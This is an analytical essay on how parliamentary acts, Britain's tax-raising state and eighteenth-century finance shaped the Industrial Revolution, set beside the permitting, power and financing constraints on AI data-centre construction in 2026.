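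Builders finished the dock in 1700, and the South Sea Company leased it in 1725. By 1756 Rotherhithe had three shipbuilding docks. The act had replaced the consent of an heir who could not yet give it, but it had not made the family's property any safer from the king.

Works in Progress counts 3,233 estate acts between 1689 and 1830. They clustered around London and in the industrializing North West, where landowners had the most to gain from putting land to new uses. Some families used the acts to grant 99-year building leases in what became Mayfair, Belgravia and Bloomsbury. Without an act, they probably could not have offered leases longer than 21 years, which was too short for a developer to recover the cost of building a house.

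### Enclosure acts

At the start of the eighteenth century, about a quarter of England's arable land lay in open-field villages. Each farmer had strips scattered across several large fields, and the villagers' animals grazed together on whichever field lay fallow. Sowing turnips or clover in the fallow year would feed animals and keep the soil fertile, but a farmer who wanted to do this had to keep his neighbours' livestock off his strips, so in practice he could not change his crops unless nearly everyone else agreed.

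An enclosure act appointed commissioners to divide the village's land. Surveyors mapped the fields, the common pasture and the waste, and recorded who had rights to them. Villagers presented their claims at public meetings, and the commissioners decided which were valid. The commissioners then gave each successful claimant a separate block of land in exchange for their old strips and shared rights.

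Parliament gradually made it harder for a few people to block a proposal. It had once required unanimous support from local landowners, but it was passing enclosure acts with 90% support by the 1740s, 80% by the 1750s, and 75% later in the century. It passed 3,682 enclosure acts between 1600 and 1815, almost all after the Revolution.

Historians disagree about how much enclosure helped farming. Works in Progress treats consolidated fields as essential to modern agriculture. But Richardson and Bogart report that Clark and the economic historian Robert Allen found only a limited positive effect on arable productivity. Enclosure may have mattered more in other ways, because enclosure acts also allowed people to drain fens, farm wasteland, and build houses and workshops on former fields near growing towns.

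### Turnpike acts and the cost of moving goods

Each parish had to maintain its roads with local labour and property taxes, even if most of the traffic came from elsewhere. It could not charge travellers, so it had little reason to provide a good road for them. A turnpike act handed a road to a trust, usually run by unpaid local landowners and merchants. The trust could charge tolls up to a fixed maximum and borrow against them. If a landowner refused to sell land needed for the road, commissioners could compel the sale. The trust's powers lapsed after 21 years unless Parliament renewed them.

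Britain had 20,000 miles of turnpike by 1840. The inflation-adjusted cost of moving a ton of goods one mile by road fell by about 40%, from about 1.2 shillings in 1700 to 0.7 in 1800. Better carriages and better-organized haulage also contributed, so the turnpike acts did not cause the whole fall. Water transport remained far cheaper, at 0.12 shillings on a navigable river in 1700. Parliament set up similar bodies to deepen rivers, and the length of navigable river rose from 850 miles in 1700 to 1,600 in 1750.

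France offers some idea of what might have happened otherwise. Richardson and Bogart cite research by Jean-Laurent Rosenthal on French canals whose returns would have far exceeded their construction costs. Local opponents, or people who wanted a larger share of the profits, could delay a canal indefinitely by suing over rights of way in slow courts. France simplified the process only after its own revolution.

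### Did the acts lead growth or follow it?

More acts and faster growth went together, but this does not show which caused the other. Richardson and Bogart tested whether Parliament passed more acts when people had more to gain from them. Low interest rates make a new road or a drained field cheaper to finance, and more trade makes it more profitable. If acts followed public demand, Parliament should have passed more of them when interest rates fell or trade grew.

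They compared yearly changes in the number of acts with changes in the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and in foreign trade between 1705 and 1830. Comparing changes matters because trade and legislation both rose over the period, so their levels would look related even if neither affected the other. Parliament passed more estate and enclosure acts when interest rates fell. Acts that created bodies such as turnpike trusts and canal companies responded to both interest rates and trade. A typical fall in the interest rate went with about five more of these acts a year, and a typical rise in trade went with nearly as many.

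Richardson and Bogart tested whether Parliament simply passed more acts of every kind in good years. They looked at acts that went through similar procedures but did not reorganize property, such as those that granted divorces or made foreigners citizens. The number of these acts did not change with interest rates, and neither did the number of corrections to earlier enclosure acts. This makes it likely that the results reflect demand for new property arrangements.

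Richardson and Bogart overstate the strength of the effect, however. A typical change in the interest rate accounts for 30% of a typical yearly change in the number of acts that set up such bodies, and a typical change in trade accounts for 27%. They add these figures and conclude that interest rates and trade explain more than half of the variation, but effects measured this way can't be added to get a share of the variance. If interest rates and trade moved independently, they would explain about 16% of the variance, and even if they always moved together, they would explain less than a third. Elections and the deaths of monarchs, which interrupted Parliament's work, also had a sizeable effect.

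The results show that economic opportunities often came before legislation. The rise in the number of acts after 1750 was therefore partly a consequence of growth, and is not by itself evidence that Parliament caused that growth. The acts may have produced further growth, but showing this requires other evidence, such as the fall in transport costs.

Demand alone was not enough, because someone had to be able to grant what people asked for. Zenobia Hough, from a family near Manchester, had found a buyer for some houses, fields and a water mill, but a legal settlement gave control of them to her husband, who had been missing for 14 years. She petitioned Parliament in 1697. Under James II, whose Parliament hardly met, she would have had nowhere to take her petition. By the 1720s Parliament could handle almost any demand for acts like the one she sought, but the steep rise in their number came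 decades later. Parliament therefore seems to have allowed growth to continue and speed up, more than it started it.

### Who lost, and why they could not stop it

Enclosure took away rights that some villagers depended on. Rights to common land were not always well defined, and Works in Progress accepts that some people lost them without adequate compensation. A family that had always grazed a cow on the common could lose its pasture if the commissioners rejected its claim. The essay maintains that enclosure benefited most people and left nearly everyone with more valuable holdings, though this comparison works best for people who had holdings to begin with.

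Richardson and Bogart likewise emphasize consent and compensation and call the process voluntary, but for some of those affected it was not. An enclosure that needed four-fifths support could go ahead over the objections of the rest. Anyone could oppose a bill, but opponents typically hired solicitors to argue their case, and Parliament represented property owners. These features helped Parliament reorganize land quickly and also made it easier to ignore the people with the weakest claims.

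Mokyr and Nye (2007), in *Distributional Coalitions, the Industrial Revolution, and the Origins of Economic Growth*, centre their explanation on these losses. They start from the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a distributional coalition, an organized group that tries to get a larger share of existing wealth, often in ways that reduce the total. Its members may have property rights that are secure but harmful, such as a monopoly. An economy that protects all existing rights equally can therefore stagnate.

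Many people in eighteenth-century Britain had an interest in resisting economic change. Poor transport protected small merchants and producers from competitors in other towns, and many landowners benefited from old customs. Small farmers, cottagers, independent artisans and local traders stood to lose from larger farms and a national market. Local interests could hold up a project for years. From 1699 to 1720, Cheshire's members of Parliament blocked a plan to make the River Weaver navigable.

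They failed to prevent these changes because large landowners and wealthy merchants had formed an alliance. The landowners had learned to profit from enclosure, canals and growing towns, so they no longer had much reason to resist commerce. Parliament gave the alliance a way to change the rules. Mokyr and Nye call it a "meta-institution", meaning one that decides how other institutions may change. It worked because even the losers generally accepted its decisions as legitimate.

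Parliament was also corrupt, and laws for particular places and purposes were practically for sale. Mokyr and Nye think this may have helped, because people who expected to profit from a change could buy the legislation they needed. Special interests shifted from defending local monopolies to seeking favours from Parliament and the state, and freer trade came only later.

Mokyr and Nye hold that the main impetus for industrialization came from technology, and that political institutions mattered because they kept opponents from suppressing that technology. In their account, the alliance suited the government because a larger army and navy required more revenue, which a growing national trade could supply more readily than further taxes on landowners. In return, the state used its military power to protect the merchants' colonial interests.

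## What did strong tax-raising states contribute?

Eighteenth-century Britain taxed its people more heavily than most of its rivals did and spent most of the money on war. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer called it a fiscal-military state, one organized to raise large taxes and loans for war. Such a state needs high state capacity, which is the ability to raise taxes, enforce law and carry out decisions. Some historians think this capacity helped Britain industrialize first. Liberal writers in the tradition of Adam Smith have tended to think that war and taxes wasted resources, and that Britain grew despite them.

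### How Britain raised the money

O'Brien (2008), in *The History, Nature and Economic Significance of an Exceptional Fiscal State*, traces the system to the Civil War of the 1640s and its aftermath rather than to the Revolution of 1688. Attempts to assess people's incomes and wealth had led to tax strikes and revolt. Later governments therefore left direct taxes largely to local gentlemen, who used old and unrealistic valuations. Governments raised extra money through customs, mainly on imports, and the excise on goods such as beer, spirits, salt and soap. Sellers included these taxes in their prices, so buyers hardly saw them. After 1713, customs and excise supplied about three-quarters of all tax revenue.

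The government also changed how it collected taxes. The Crown had long leased this work to businessmen known as tax farmers, who paid it a fixed yearly sum, lent it money and kept whatever else they collected. When profits fell, tax farmers spent less on collection and let some taxable goods go untaxed. Charles II's ministers replaced the customs farmers with royal officials in 1670, and did the same for the excise twelve years later. France kept tax farming until its revolution. Brewer thought the English excise was closer to a modern bureaucracy than any other government agency in eighteenth-century Europe.

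Under William III, Parliament voted on taxes every year and almost never refused them. O'Brien therefore gives Parliament a smaller role than North and Weingast do, and argues that ministers made most of the real decisions. In his view, Britain stood out because its indirect taxes applied throughout the kingdom with few exemptions. In France and Spain, privileges kept taxes low for many provinces, towns, nobles and church bodies.

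Wars required money faster than taxes could raise it, so the government borrowed and used later taxes to pay the interest. Just before the Revolution, taxes took only 3–4% of national income, and the royal debt was about £2 million by O'Brien's estimate, twice the figure North and Weingast give. Soon after Waterloo in 1815, peacetime taxes were about fifteen times higher, though the economy had only about tripled, and the debt had reached 2.7 times national income. Debt payments took 24% of tax revenue in 1698–1702 and about 60% after the Napoleonic Wars.

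Overseas trade accounted for 54% of the growth in Britain's customs and excise revenue between 1689 and 1818, according to Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues (2025). *Dissecting the Sinews of Power* uses archival records to separate the revenue by product and classifies each tax by where the goods came from or went. The 54% is probably an underestimate, because the paper counts doubtful cases such as salt as domestic. Brewer had treated the excise as a tax on goods made in Britain, which made the rise in revenue look mainly domestic. But excise officers also taxed tea, wine, tobacco and foreign spirits, while customs officers taxed British coal. Britain's tax system therefore relied more on overseas trade and empire, and less on domestic production, than Brewer believed.

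### Britain compared with France and China

The available estimates for other countries are rough. Most of those below come from a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Was there ever a Chinese tea party?* (2011), and the figure for England before 1688 is O'Brien's.

| State and period | Taxes | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Song China, 1080 | about 13% | national income |
| Ming China, 1550 | 6–8% | national income |
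| England, just before 1688 | 3–4% | national income |
| Qing China, 1750–1800 | 5% | national product |
| France, 1750–1800 | 9–13% | commodity production |
| Britain, 1750–1800 | 16–24% | commodity production |

Commodity production leaves out services, so the French and British figures would be lower as shares of national income. The gap between Britain and France is more reliable than the gap between either country and China.

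Heavy taxation was not sufficient for industrialization. Song China taxed a far larger share of income than Stuart England, and no industrial revolution followed. The Dutch Republic may have had the highest taxes in Europe for more than a century, but it did not industrialize first. Heavy taxation also does not seem to have been necessary for growth to begin. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right that English productivity started rising around 1600, it rose for most of a century under a government that collected very little tax.

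### Why war strengthened some states and destroyed others

European rulers fought constantly long before they built strong states. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, attribute the later rise of strong states to the rising cost of war. Cannon could knock down medieval walls, so rulers built thick earthen fortresses, which were enormously expensive. They also began to keep trained soldiers and warships ready in peacetime, and victory came to depend more on money.

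In their model, two rulers decide how much to spend on taking control of taxation from local lords. This costs more in a divided country, where more lords have to be bought off or defeated. If money has little effect on who wins a war, building a tax system is a bad investment, because a poorer neighbour may still conquer the country. If money matters a great deal, the ruler of a cohesive country has a strong reason to invest, but the ruler of a divided one may give up, since he would probably lose anyway.

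The model also predicts who will attack. The winner takes the future revenue of both countries, but the war destroys part of it. A ruler whose revenue is *R* gains from fighting if

*p* × σ × (*R* + *R*′) ≥ *R*,

where *p* is his chance of winning, *R*′ is his opponent's revenue and σ is the share of revenue that survives the war. Suppose the richer ruler has 100, the poorer has 50, and 90% survives. The prize is then 135. The poorer ruler gains from war if his chance of winning is above 37%, and the richer ruler if his is above 74%. When money hardly affects the outcome, the poorer ruler has nearly an even chance and attacks. When money gives the richer ruler an 80% chance, he attacks and absorbs his neighbour.

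Gennaioli and Voth compare this account with data on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the side with more tax revenue won less than half the time. Afterwards it won more often than its opponent, and a bigger revenue advantage brought more victories. Divided states were also more likely to fall behind. For them, the chance that tax revenue would fall relative to wages over a 50-year period rose from 12.5% before 1650 to 33% afterwards, compared with a rise from zero to 12.5% for cohesive states.

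England's tax take per person rose from 1.5 times the daily urban wage in 1500 to 15.5 times in 1780, while the Ottoman Empire's fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5% of it in 1780. Its assembly of nobles could act only unanimously, which blocked reform, and its neighbours eventually divided the whole country among themselves.

The statistical evidence for a turning point around 1650 is weaker than the simple comparison suggests. Only 38 of the earlier battles had enough data for the main regression. The estimated effect of money is larger after 1650, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Gennaioli and Voth say their tests check whether the data fit their theory and do not prove that costly war caused states to grow.

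War has not had this effect everywhere. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* contrasts Europe with Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It lists conditions that scholars think must hold for rivalry to build a state, including some existing state capacity, social cohesion, and land scarce enough to be worth defending. Britain met several of these conditions and, as an island, was also cheaper to defend.

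### How a strong state could have helped industry

A state can win wars without helping industry grow. O'Brien points out that British ministers had no strategy for long-term economic growth and spent the overwhelming share of taxes on the military. Any benefit to industry was mostly a side effect.

The navy's protection of trade is the most plausible benefit. By the early eighteenth century, Britain had overtaken first the Dutch and then the French at sea. Merchants could ship goods with less fear of losing them, and British exporters gained access to colonial markets. Import duties also shielded manufacturers at home from foreign competitors, though British buyers paid more for the goods covered. O'Brien believes naval power helped bring about industrialization, but admits it is easier to explain how the fiscal state arose than to connect it systematically to industry.

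Military orders also created demand. In 1780 a 74-gun warship cost £50,000 to build, about ten times as much as the largest factory in England. Few private customers could have placed orders on that scale for timber, iron, rope and guns. But the government got the money from taxpayers and lenders, who would otherwise have spent or invested much of it themselves. Military orders could have sped up industrialization if suppliers learned better methods from filling them that were useful elsewhere, or hired workers who would otherwise have been idle. We can't tell from the cost of the ships how often either happened.

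The benefits of internal order are harder to measure because nobody recorded the losses it prevented. After the Civil War, Britain avoided another long war at home, and its courts and soldiers protected property from theft and riot, though this often harmed poor people who challenged property owners. O'Brien calls security and order prerequisites for any kind of economic growth. His claim is more convincing for an economy with factories, long-distance trade and large stocks of goods, but it is too broad as stated, because people took up farming thousands of years before the first states.

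A central government could also join local markets together. Gennaioli and Voth's model shows why. Suppose a weaver can make cloth worth 10 by buying yarn in the next district, or cloth worth 8 by using only local materials. If the lords of both districts each take 20% of the more valuable cloth, the weaver keeps 6. The weaver would keep 6.4 by using local materials and paying only one lord, and so makes the less valuable cloth. A single ruler who took 20% once would leave the weaver with 8 from the more valuable cloth, so the weaver would make that instead. Spain largely failed to remove its internal divisions. Britain had fewer to begin with, and the union of 1707 brought Scotland into the same market.

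### What it cost, and who paid

These benefits came with heavy taxes that fell disproportionately on the poor. O'Brien (2007), in *The Triumph and Denouement of the British Fiscal State*, reports that when the wars with revolutionary France began in 1793, taxes fell mainly on household spending. Taxes on beer, tea, sugar and tobacco raised revenue reliably because people kept buying these goods when prices rose. For the same reason, labourers had trouble avoiding the taxes, which took a larger share of their income than of landowners' income. Britain introduced an income tax only in 1799 and repealed it soon after Waterloo.

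Much of this revenue went to people who had lent the government money, and by the end of the Napoleonic Wars their share was more than half. Some of it returned to the economy as spending or investment, but the ships, gunpowder and lives lost in the wars could not be recovered. Britain also lost its American colonies after trying to make the colonists pay part of the cost of their own defence. O'Brien notes that historians have never measured how much military spending was avoidable waste.

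It is therefore hard to say whether Britain would have industrialized faster with lower taxes. That depends partly on what would have happened to its trade if France had won the wars. Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity growth rose after 1810, when taxes were near their peak, so heavy taxation did not prevent faster growth, though it may have delayed it.

Empire and slavery supported the British state partly through taxes collected in Britain, which a count of colonial taxes would miss. O'Brien argues that most European empires sent home little or no net revenue after paying for conquest, defence and administration. But people in Britain paid taxes on the goods those colonies produced. By 1818, tea, tobacco, coffee, spices and sugar supplied more than half of the tax revenue from overseas trade, and enslaved people had grown much of the sugar and tobacco. Dal Bó and colleagues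 describe a possible cycle in which the navy secured trade, and taxes on that trade paid for the navy to secure more.

Slavery may also have contributed through the profits of planters, traders and their suppliers, and through colonial demand for British goods. Research associated with the historian Eric Williams gives these a large role in industrialization. The tax figures cannot test that argument because they don't measure what slave owners earned or invested in industry. They do show that a substantial part of the fiscal-military state depended on coercion overseas, so its success is not simply evidence for efficient government.

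### The state's role in an AI takeoff

An AI takeoff would also depend on governments, though probably less on their ability to tax goods such as beer. AI systems run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. Governments or the bodies they regulate plan power grids and decide who may connect to them. Governments also issue building and pollution permits, and they can fund AI through grants and tax breaks or buy it for their armies and offices. They can also restrain AI with legal force, which a laboratory's voluntary pause lacks.

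Texas became a test of several of these roles in 2026. By August, companies had asked to connect projects that would use an estimated 474 gigawatts to the main Texas grid (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The grid's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. Many of the projects will probably never be built. The state's chief utility regulator said that much of the demand "will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Developers can file several requests for one project and build wherever they get power first.

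A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, was meant to discourage speculative requests. Applicants now have to show that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests in the state, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and accept being cut off in an emergency. The law did not settle whether the remaining projects would raise household bills, strain water supplies or make the grid less reliable.

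On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the grid operator ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas) and the state's utility regulators to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection. He stopped approvals until they had finished. According to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting With State Agency* (2026), he asked for an audit of water use on 14 September, and on 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data-centre projects.

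In October, campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through despite the order to stop them. The agency said it had suspended the permits, then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

The environmental permit freeze ended on 16 November, after about eight weeks. By then, ERCOT had collected answers from 93% of 465 projects but had not published its findings. It plans to do so on 10 December, and the utility regulators are due to discuss them a week later. The first new permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. The November announcement did not lift the separate pause on grid connections. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January 2027. She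 has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The pause shows that a government can quickly hold up AI construction without passing a new law. It is much weaker evidence that permits limit the overall pace of AI, because projects that already had approval continued. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two of eight buildings at a large campus in Abilene came online around 1 November. Many of the requests are speculative, so the 474 gigawatts don't reliably measure how much construction the pause delayed.

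Texas officials had authority over the grid but lacked basic information about which companies intended to build. Eighteenth-century British governments similarly lacked information about personal incomes, so they taxed goods they could see. Senate Bill 6 takes a comparable approach by requiring companies to show their intentions through payments and proof of a site. With better information, regulators could approve serious projects sooner and would have less reason to halt all projects.

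Some companies are trying to avoid the grid altogether. Kern describes a gas plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without a grid connection. Such private generation is a substitute in Gerschenkron's sense, because it supplies power that the public grid cannot expand fast enough to provide. Companies still need the state, since a gas plant requires an air-pollution permit, and the September order covered those permits too.

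## Has finance set the pace of takeoffs, and could it pace AI?

A company with a permit and a power supply for a data centre still has to raise the money to build it, as cotton mill owners did in the 1780s. Both spend heavily before they earn anything. If savers will not lend, or the law stops them from lending on terms they would accept, a profitable project may have to wait.

In Britain this problem should have eased after 1688, when a financial revolution brought tradable public debt, a central bank and securities markets. Historians disagree about whether these changes helped manufacturers as well as the government, or whether government borrowing left manufacturers with less to borrow.

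### Banks and markets after 1688

Many of the techniques were Dutch. Merchants in Amsterdam paid each other with bills of exchange, written orders to pay a sum on a set date, and the holder could sell a bill before that date. Investors there had traded shares in the Dutch East India Company since the early seventeenth century. A lender who can sell his claim does not need to wait for repayment, so he will lend for longer and accept a lower rate.

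William III's Dutch advisers helped bring these methods to London. In return for the £1.2 million loan of 1694, the lenders received the right to form the Bank of England, which took deposits and issued notes. Private banks, some founded by goldsmiths, developed alongside it. By one conservative count, London had 24 banks in 1725 and 52 in 1785.

Banks outside London, known as country banks, came later. England had about a dozen in 1750 and several hundred by 1810. Many of their founders were merchants, brewers or manufacturers who began by handling payments for their neighbours. A country banker would buy a manufacturer's bill for slightly less than its face value, which gave the manufacturer cash months before his customer paid. Until 1826 the law limited every English bank except the Bank of England to six partners, so country banks stayed small and often failed.

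Investment in Britain rose slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated it at about 6% of national product in 1760 and 12% in 1831. Rostow had expected this doubling to take a decade or two, but it took about seventy years. Much of the new investment equipped a growing population. Temin and Voth (2005) note in *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution* that British workers in 1830 each had roughly the same amount of equipment and buildings as their great-grandparents.

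### How factories paid for themselves

Early factories were cheap. The largest in England cost about £5,000 in 1780, a sum that a few partners could raise from relatives or from profits in trade. Many manufacturers started smaller, in rented buildings. They bought raw cotton with a bill payable in several months and tried to sell the yarn before the bill fell due, so their suppliers in effect lent them the money for materials.

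Profits then paid for machines. Suppose a mill owner has £1,000 of capital and earns 20% a year on it. If his family lives on £50 and he reinvests the other £150, his capital grows by 15%. At that rate it doubles in five years without a bank loan. If profits fall to 8% and the family still needs £50, he can reinvest only £30. His capital then grows by 3%, and doubling at that rate takes more than twenty years.

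An industry can start this way without long-term lending, which fits Gerschenkron's view that English firms needed banks less than German ones did. But this approach favours people who already have some capital, and it ties growth to past profits. A canal or railway earns little until it is nearly complete, so its promoters couldn't start small and expand, and they needed outside investors from the beginning.

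Local banks could therefore have affected the pace of industrialization even if factories could start without them. Heblich and Trew (2019) tested this in *Banking and Industrialization* with employment data from 10,528 parishes in England and Wales. They compared how many people worked in finance in 1817 with how fast industrial employment grew between then and 1881.

Bankers may have opened branches where they expected industry to grow, which would make banks look more useful than they were. In an earlier version of their paper, Heblich and Trew address this by predicting where banks would be in 1817 from the locations of country banks founded before anyone could have foreseen industrialization. This helps only if those locations had no other lasting advantage. A town that attracted an early bank because it had good roads and busy merchants might have industrialized faster anyway.

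In the published version, a typical difference in finance employment between parishes (one standard deviation) added 0.93 percentage points a year to industrial employment growth. Over 64 years, that would make a parish's industrial workforce about 80% larger than it would otherwise have been. Heblich and Trew also find that banks encouraged the growth of towns and a shift into more capital-intensive industries.

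The effect on Britain as a whole was probably smaller, because a comparison between parishes counts a worker's move to a parish with a bank as growth, and some of these workers would have had industrial jobs elsewhere. The study also begins decades after industrialization did. It is good evidence that banks influenced where industry spread and how fast it grew there, but it cannot show that banks were a prerequisite.

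### Did war borrowing take money from industry?

The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1984 that Britain's growth was slow during industrialization because the government borrowed so much for war. If savings are limited, money lent to the government cannot also be lent to businesses, an effect economists call crowding out. Williamson assumed that private investment fell by the full amount of government borrowing, and calculated that without the wars against France, real income would have grown about 1.5 percentage points faster a year, which would have roughly doubled Britain's growth rate.

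Competition for savings should raise interest rates, so critics looked for a rise. Heim and Mirowski (1987), in *Interest Rates and Crowding-Out During Britain's Industrial Revolution*, concluded that the limited evidence did not support Williamson. Nominal rates were somewhat higher during the wars that began in 1793, but real rates were lower. Heim and Mirowski also objected to his use of changes in the government's total debt, which could differ from the cash it received. They questioned whether a model with full employment and little foreign capital fitted Britain. Dutch investors and people moving their money out of wartime Europe bought some of the debt, so British savers did not have to fund all of it.

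Real rates are hard to interpret in this period because they should reflect the inflation lenders expected, and many people thought prices would fall again after the war. A lender could therefore expect a high real return even though inflation later made the actual return low. For this reason, Black and Gilmore (1990), in *Crowding Out during Britain's Industrial Revolution*, used nominal rates, and they found that heavy borrowing after 1793 raised them after a delay.

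Temin and Voth think both sides relied on the wrong evidence. Usury laws capped interest on private loans at 6% until 1714 and 5% afterwards, but did not apply to the government. Once private rates reached the cap, lenders had to ration credit when money grew scarcer, refusing some borrowers who would have paid more. A historian who looked only at interest rates would therefore miss the shortage of credit.

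Lenders sometimes ration credit even without a cap on interest rates, because a borrower who offers a very high rate may be the least likely to repay. Adam Smith defended usury limits partly on these grounds. He feared that at 8% or 10% most loans would go to "prodigals and projectors", meaning spendthrifts and promoters of risky schemes, and that sober borrowers would drop out.

Temin and Voth measured rationing directly, using the balance sheets of Hoare's, a private bank in London's West End, from 1702 to 1862. In the early eighteenth century the bank made 92% of its loans at the legal maximum interest rate. During the Seven Years' War (1756–63) it told a client, "At present we do not advance Money to anyone on any security". Hoare's paid no interest on deposits, and its customers were withdrawing money to buy interest-bearing government bonds. The bank prepared for these withdrawals by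 holding more cash and calling in loans, half of which ran for less than 281 days.

Temin and Voth compared the bank's lending with its long-run trend. Lending was below trend in 68% of war years and 37% of peacetime years. In their main regressions, lending was typically 2–3.4% lower when government debt was 10% above its own trend. A second method, which let the effect build up over time, gave a larger response, with an 8% rise in debt reducing lending by 3% in the first year and 5.5% by the third.

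They describe this as substantial crowding out, but smaller than the one-for-one effect Williamson assumed. The comparison is misleading because Williamson's assumption was about pounds and their estimate is about percentages. A 1% rise in government debt could be a larger sum than a 1% fall in total private lending if the debt was several times larger than the lending. Nobody knows how large total private lending was, so we can't use the Hoare's figures to work out how many pounds private borrowers lost for each pound the government raised.

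The evidence linking lending to industrial output is weaker still. In war years when Hoare's lending was below trend, industrial output averaged 6% below its trend, but when lending held up, output was 3.7% above trend, about the same as in peacetime. Temin and Voth infer that war hurt industry largely by restricting credit. But an expensive war could also have disrupted trade and reduced demand while driving up government borrowing, so lending and output might have fallen together without one causing the other.

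Hoare's also had a select clientele, who borrowed on mortgages, securities and jewellery. A squeeze on its lending would have affected mill owners who relied on profits and trade credit only indirectly. Temin and Voth say they cannot know how representative Hoare's was, and use it because they found no comparable records from another bank.

They also doubt that Britain would have had the same banks without the debt. Depositors may have been willing to leave money at Hoare's because they could move it into safe bonds whenever the government needed a loan. If so, war borrowing could have reduced lending for a few years at a time while strengthening banking over a century. It might even have helped manufacturers by lowering wages. A landowner who bought bonds had less to spend on draining fields or building barns, so he hired fewer labourers, and mills could pay workers less and keep more profit.

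The usury cap was a simpler obstacle. *Private borrowing during the financial revolution*, also by Temin and Voth, finds that bank credit in the early eighteenth century was cheap but not widely available. Parliament had made the government a better borrower, but it made private loans harder to get when it lowered the cap in 1714, because a bank could no longer charge enough to cover the risk of lending to many of its previous customers. Britain still industrialized under a 5% cap, so industrialization did not require uncapped interest rates, although they might have sped it up.

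### Who is paying for AI

Until recently, the largest builders of AI data centres financed them mostly from the profits of existing businesses, much as mill owners financed machines. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft are the biggest hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on an enormous scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year.

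The table gives their spending plans for 2026 and their third-quarter free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital spending. The cash-flow figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
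| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Some of this money goes to warehouses, offices and ordinary computing, so the totals overstate spending on AI, but they also leave out other large builders. The rating agency Moody's expects five hyperscalers (these four and Oracle) and the data-centre company CoreWeave together to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). In the twelve months to June, the six companies generated $644 billion in cash after paying dividends.

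Borrowing covers much of the gap. *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, gives two counts of the bonds the five hyperscalers sold in 2026. The rating agency Fitch counted $277 billion by 11 November, compared with $108 billion in 2025 and less than $50 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. The data company LSEG counted over $370 billion by 4 November, about a fifth of all bonds sold by US companies with good credit ratings. The counts use different definitions, but both show rapid growth. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to pay for about 35% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027.

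Companies are also selling shares. *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI* describes Meta's plan to sell $37.5 billion of common and preferred stock and then up to $60 billion more over time. Alphabet had announced a sale of $84.75 billion in June. The chipmaker Nvidia said it would buy $3 billion of Meta's stock. Since Meta is one of Nvidia's largest customers, Nvidia will probably get some of that money back as payment for chips. Such deals make demand look stronger than it would if buyers had to find all their money elsewhere.

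The hyperscalers have reversed the sequence that Gerschenkron saw in Germany, where firms relied on banks early and later outgrew them. The hyperscalers turned to outside investors when they were already mature and very profitable, because they wanted to spend more than they earned.

### Is money already holding AI back?

*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) suggests that credit may determine the pace of AI. Brill manages corporate bonds for the investment company Invesco, so he has an interest in presenting bond investors as important, but bond prices do show that lenders have become more cautious. A Meta bond sold in November and due in 2056 paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt. For a comparable bond in April, that premium was about 0.9 points lower.

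This is a small cost for Meta, which sold $25 billion of bonds in early November. An extra 0.9 percentage points on all of them would come to $225 million a year, less than 0.2% of its planned capital spending. CoreWeave is in a much weaker position. One of its bonds, which pays 9.625% interest on face value, fell to 74.9% of that value. A buyer at that price would earn nearly 13% a year in interest alone, and CoreWeave would probably have to offer new lenders something similar.

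Doubts about returns are one reason for the higher prices. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, yet Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its overall revenue and earnings missed expectations. One of investors' worries was that AI was hurting Google's search business. According to Teleborsa's *Fitch* (2026), Fitch thinks the leading AI laboratories have lost some of their pricing power, which raises questions about whether investment can continue at this level.

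So far, though, shortages of equipment and electricity seem to limit the largest firms more than money does. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Moody's reports that manufacturers have sold nearly all the memory for AI systems they expect to make in 2027 and 2028. It thinks more expensive funding could eventually slow spending, especially at companies with weaker finances. Fitch expects no significant fall in capital spending in 2027.

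AI may be crowding out other borrowers in the meantime. Fitch warns that a more volatile bond market could raise costs for health-care, technology and utility companies that must refinance soon. Here the heavy borrower is private, whereas in Williamson's argument it was the government. Higher costs for utilities could also hurt AI, because utilities build many of the power lines that data centres need.

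British railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income in 1847, on common estimates. The four hyperscalers plan to spend a little over 2% of US national income in 2026, assuming that income is roughly $32 trillion, though some of the spending will be in other countries. By this measure, the AI boom is about a third as large as the railway boom was at its height.

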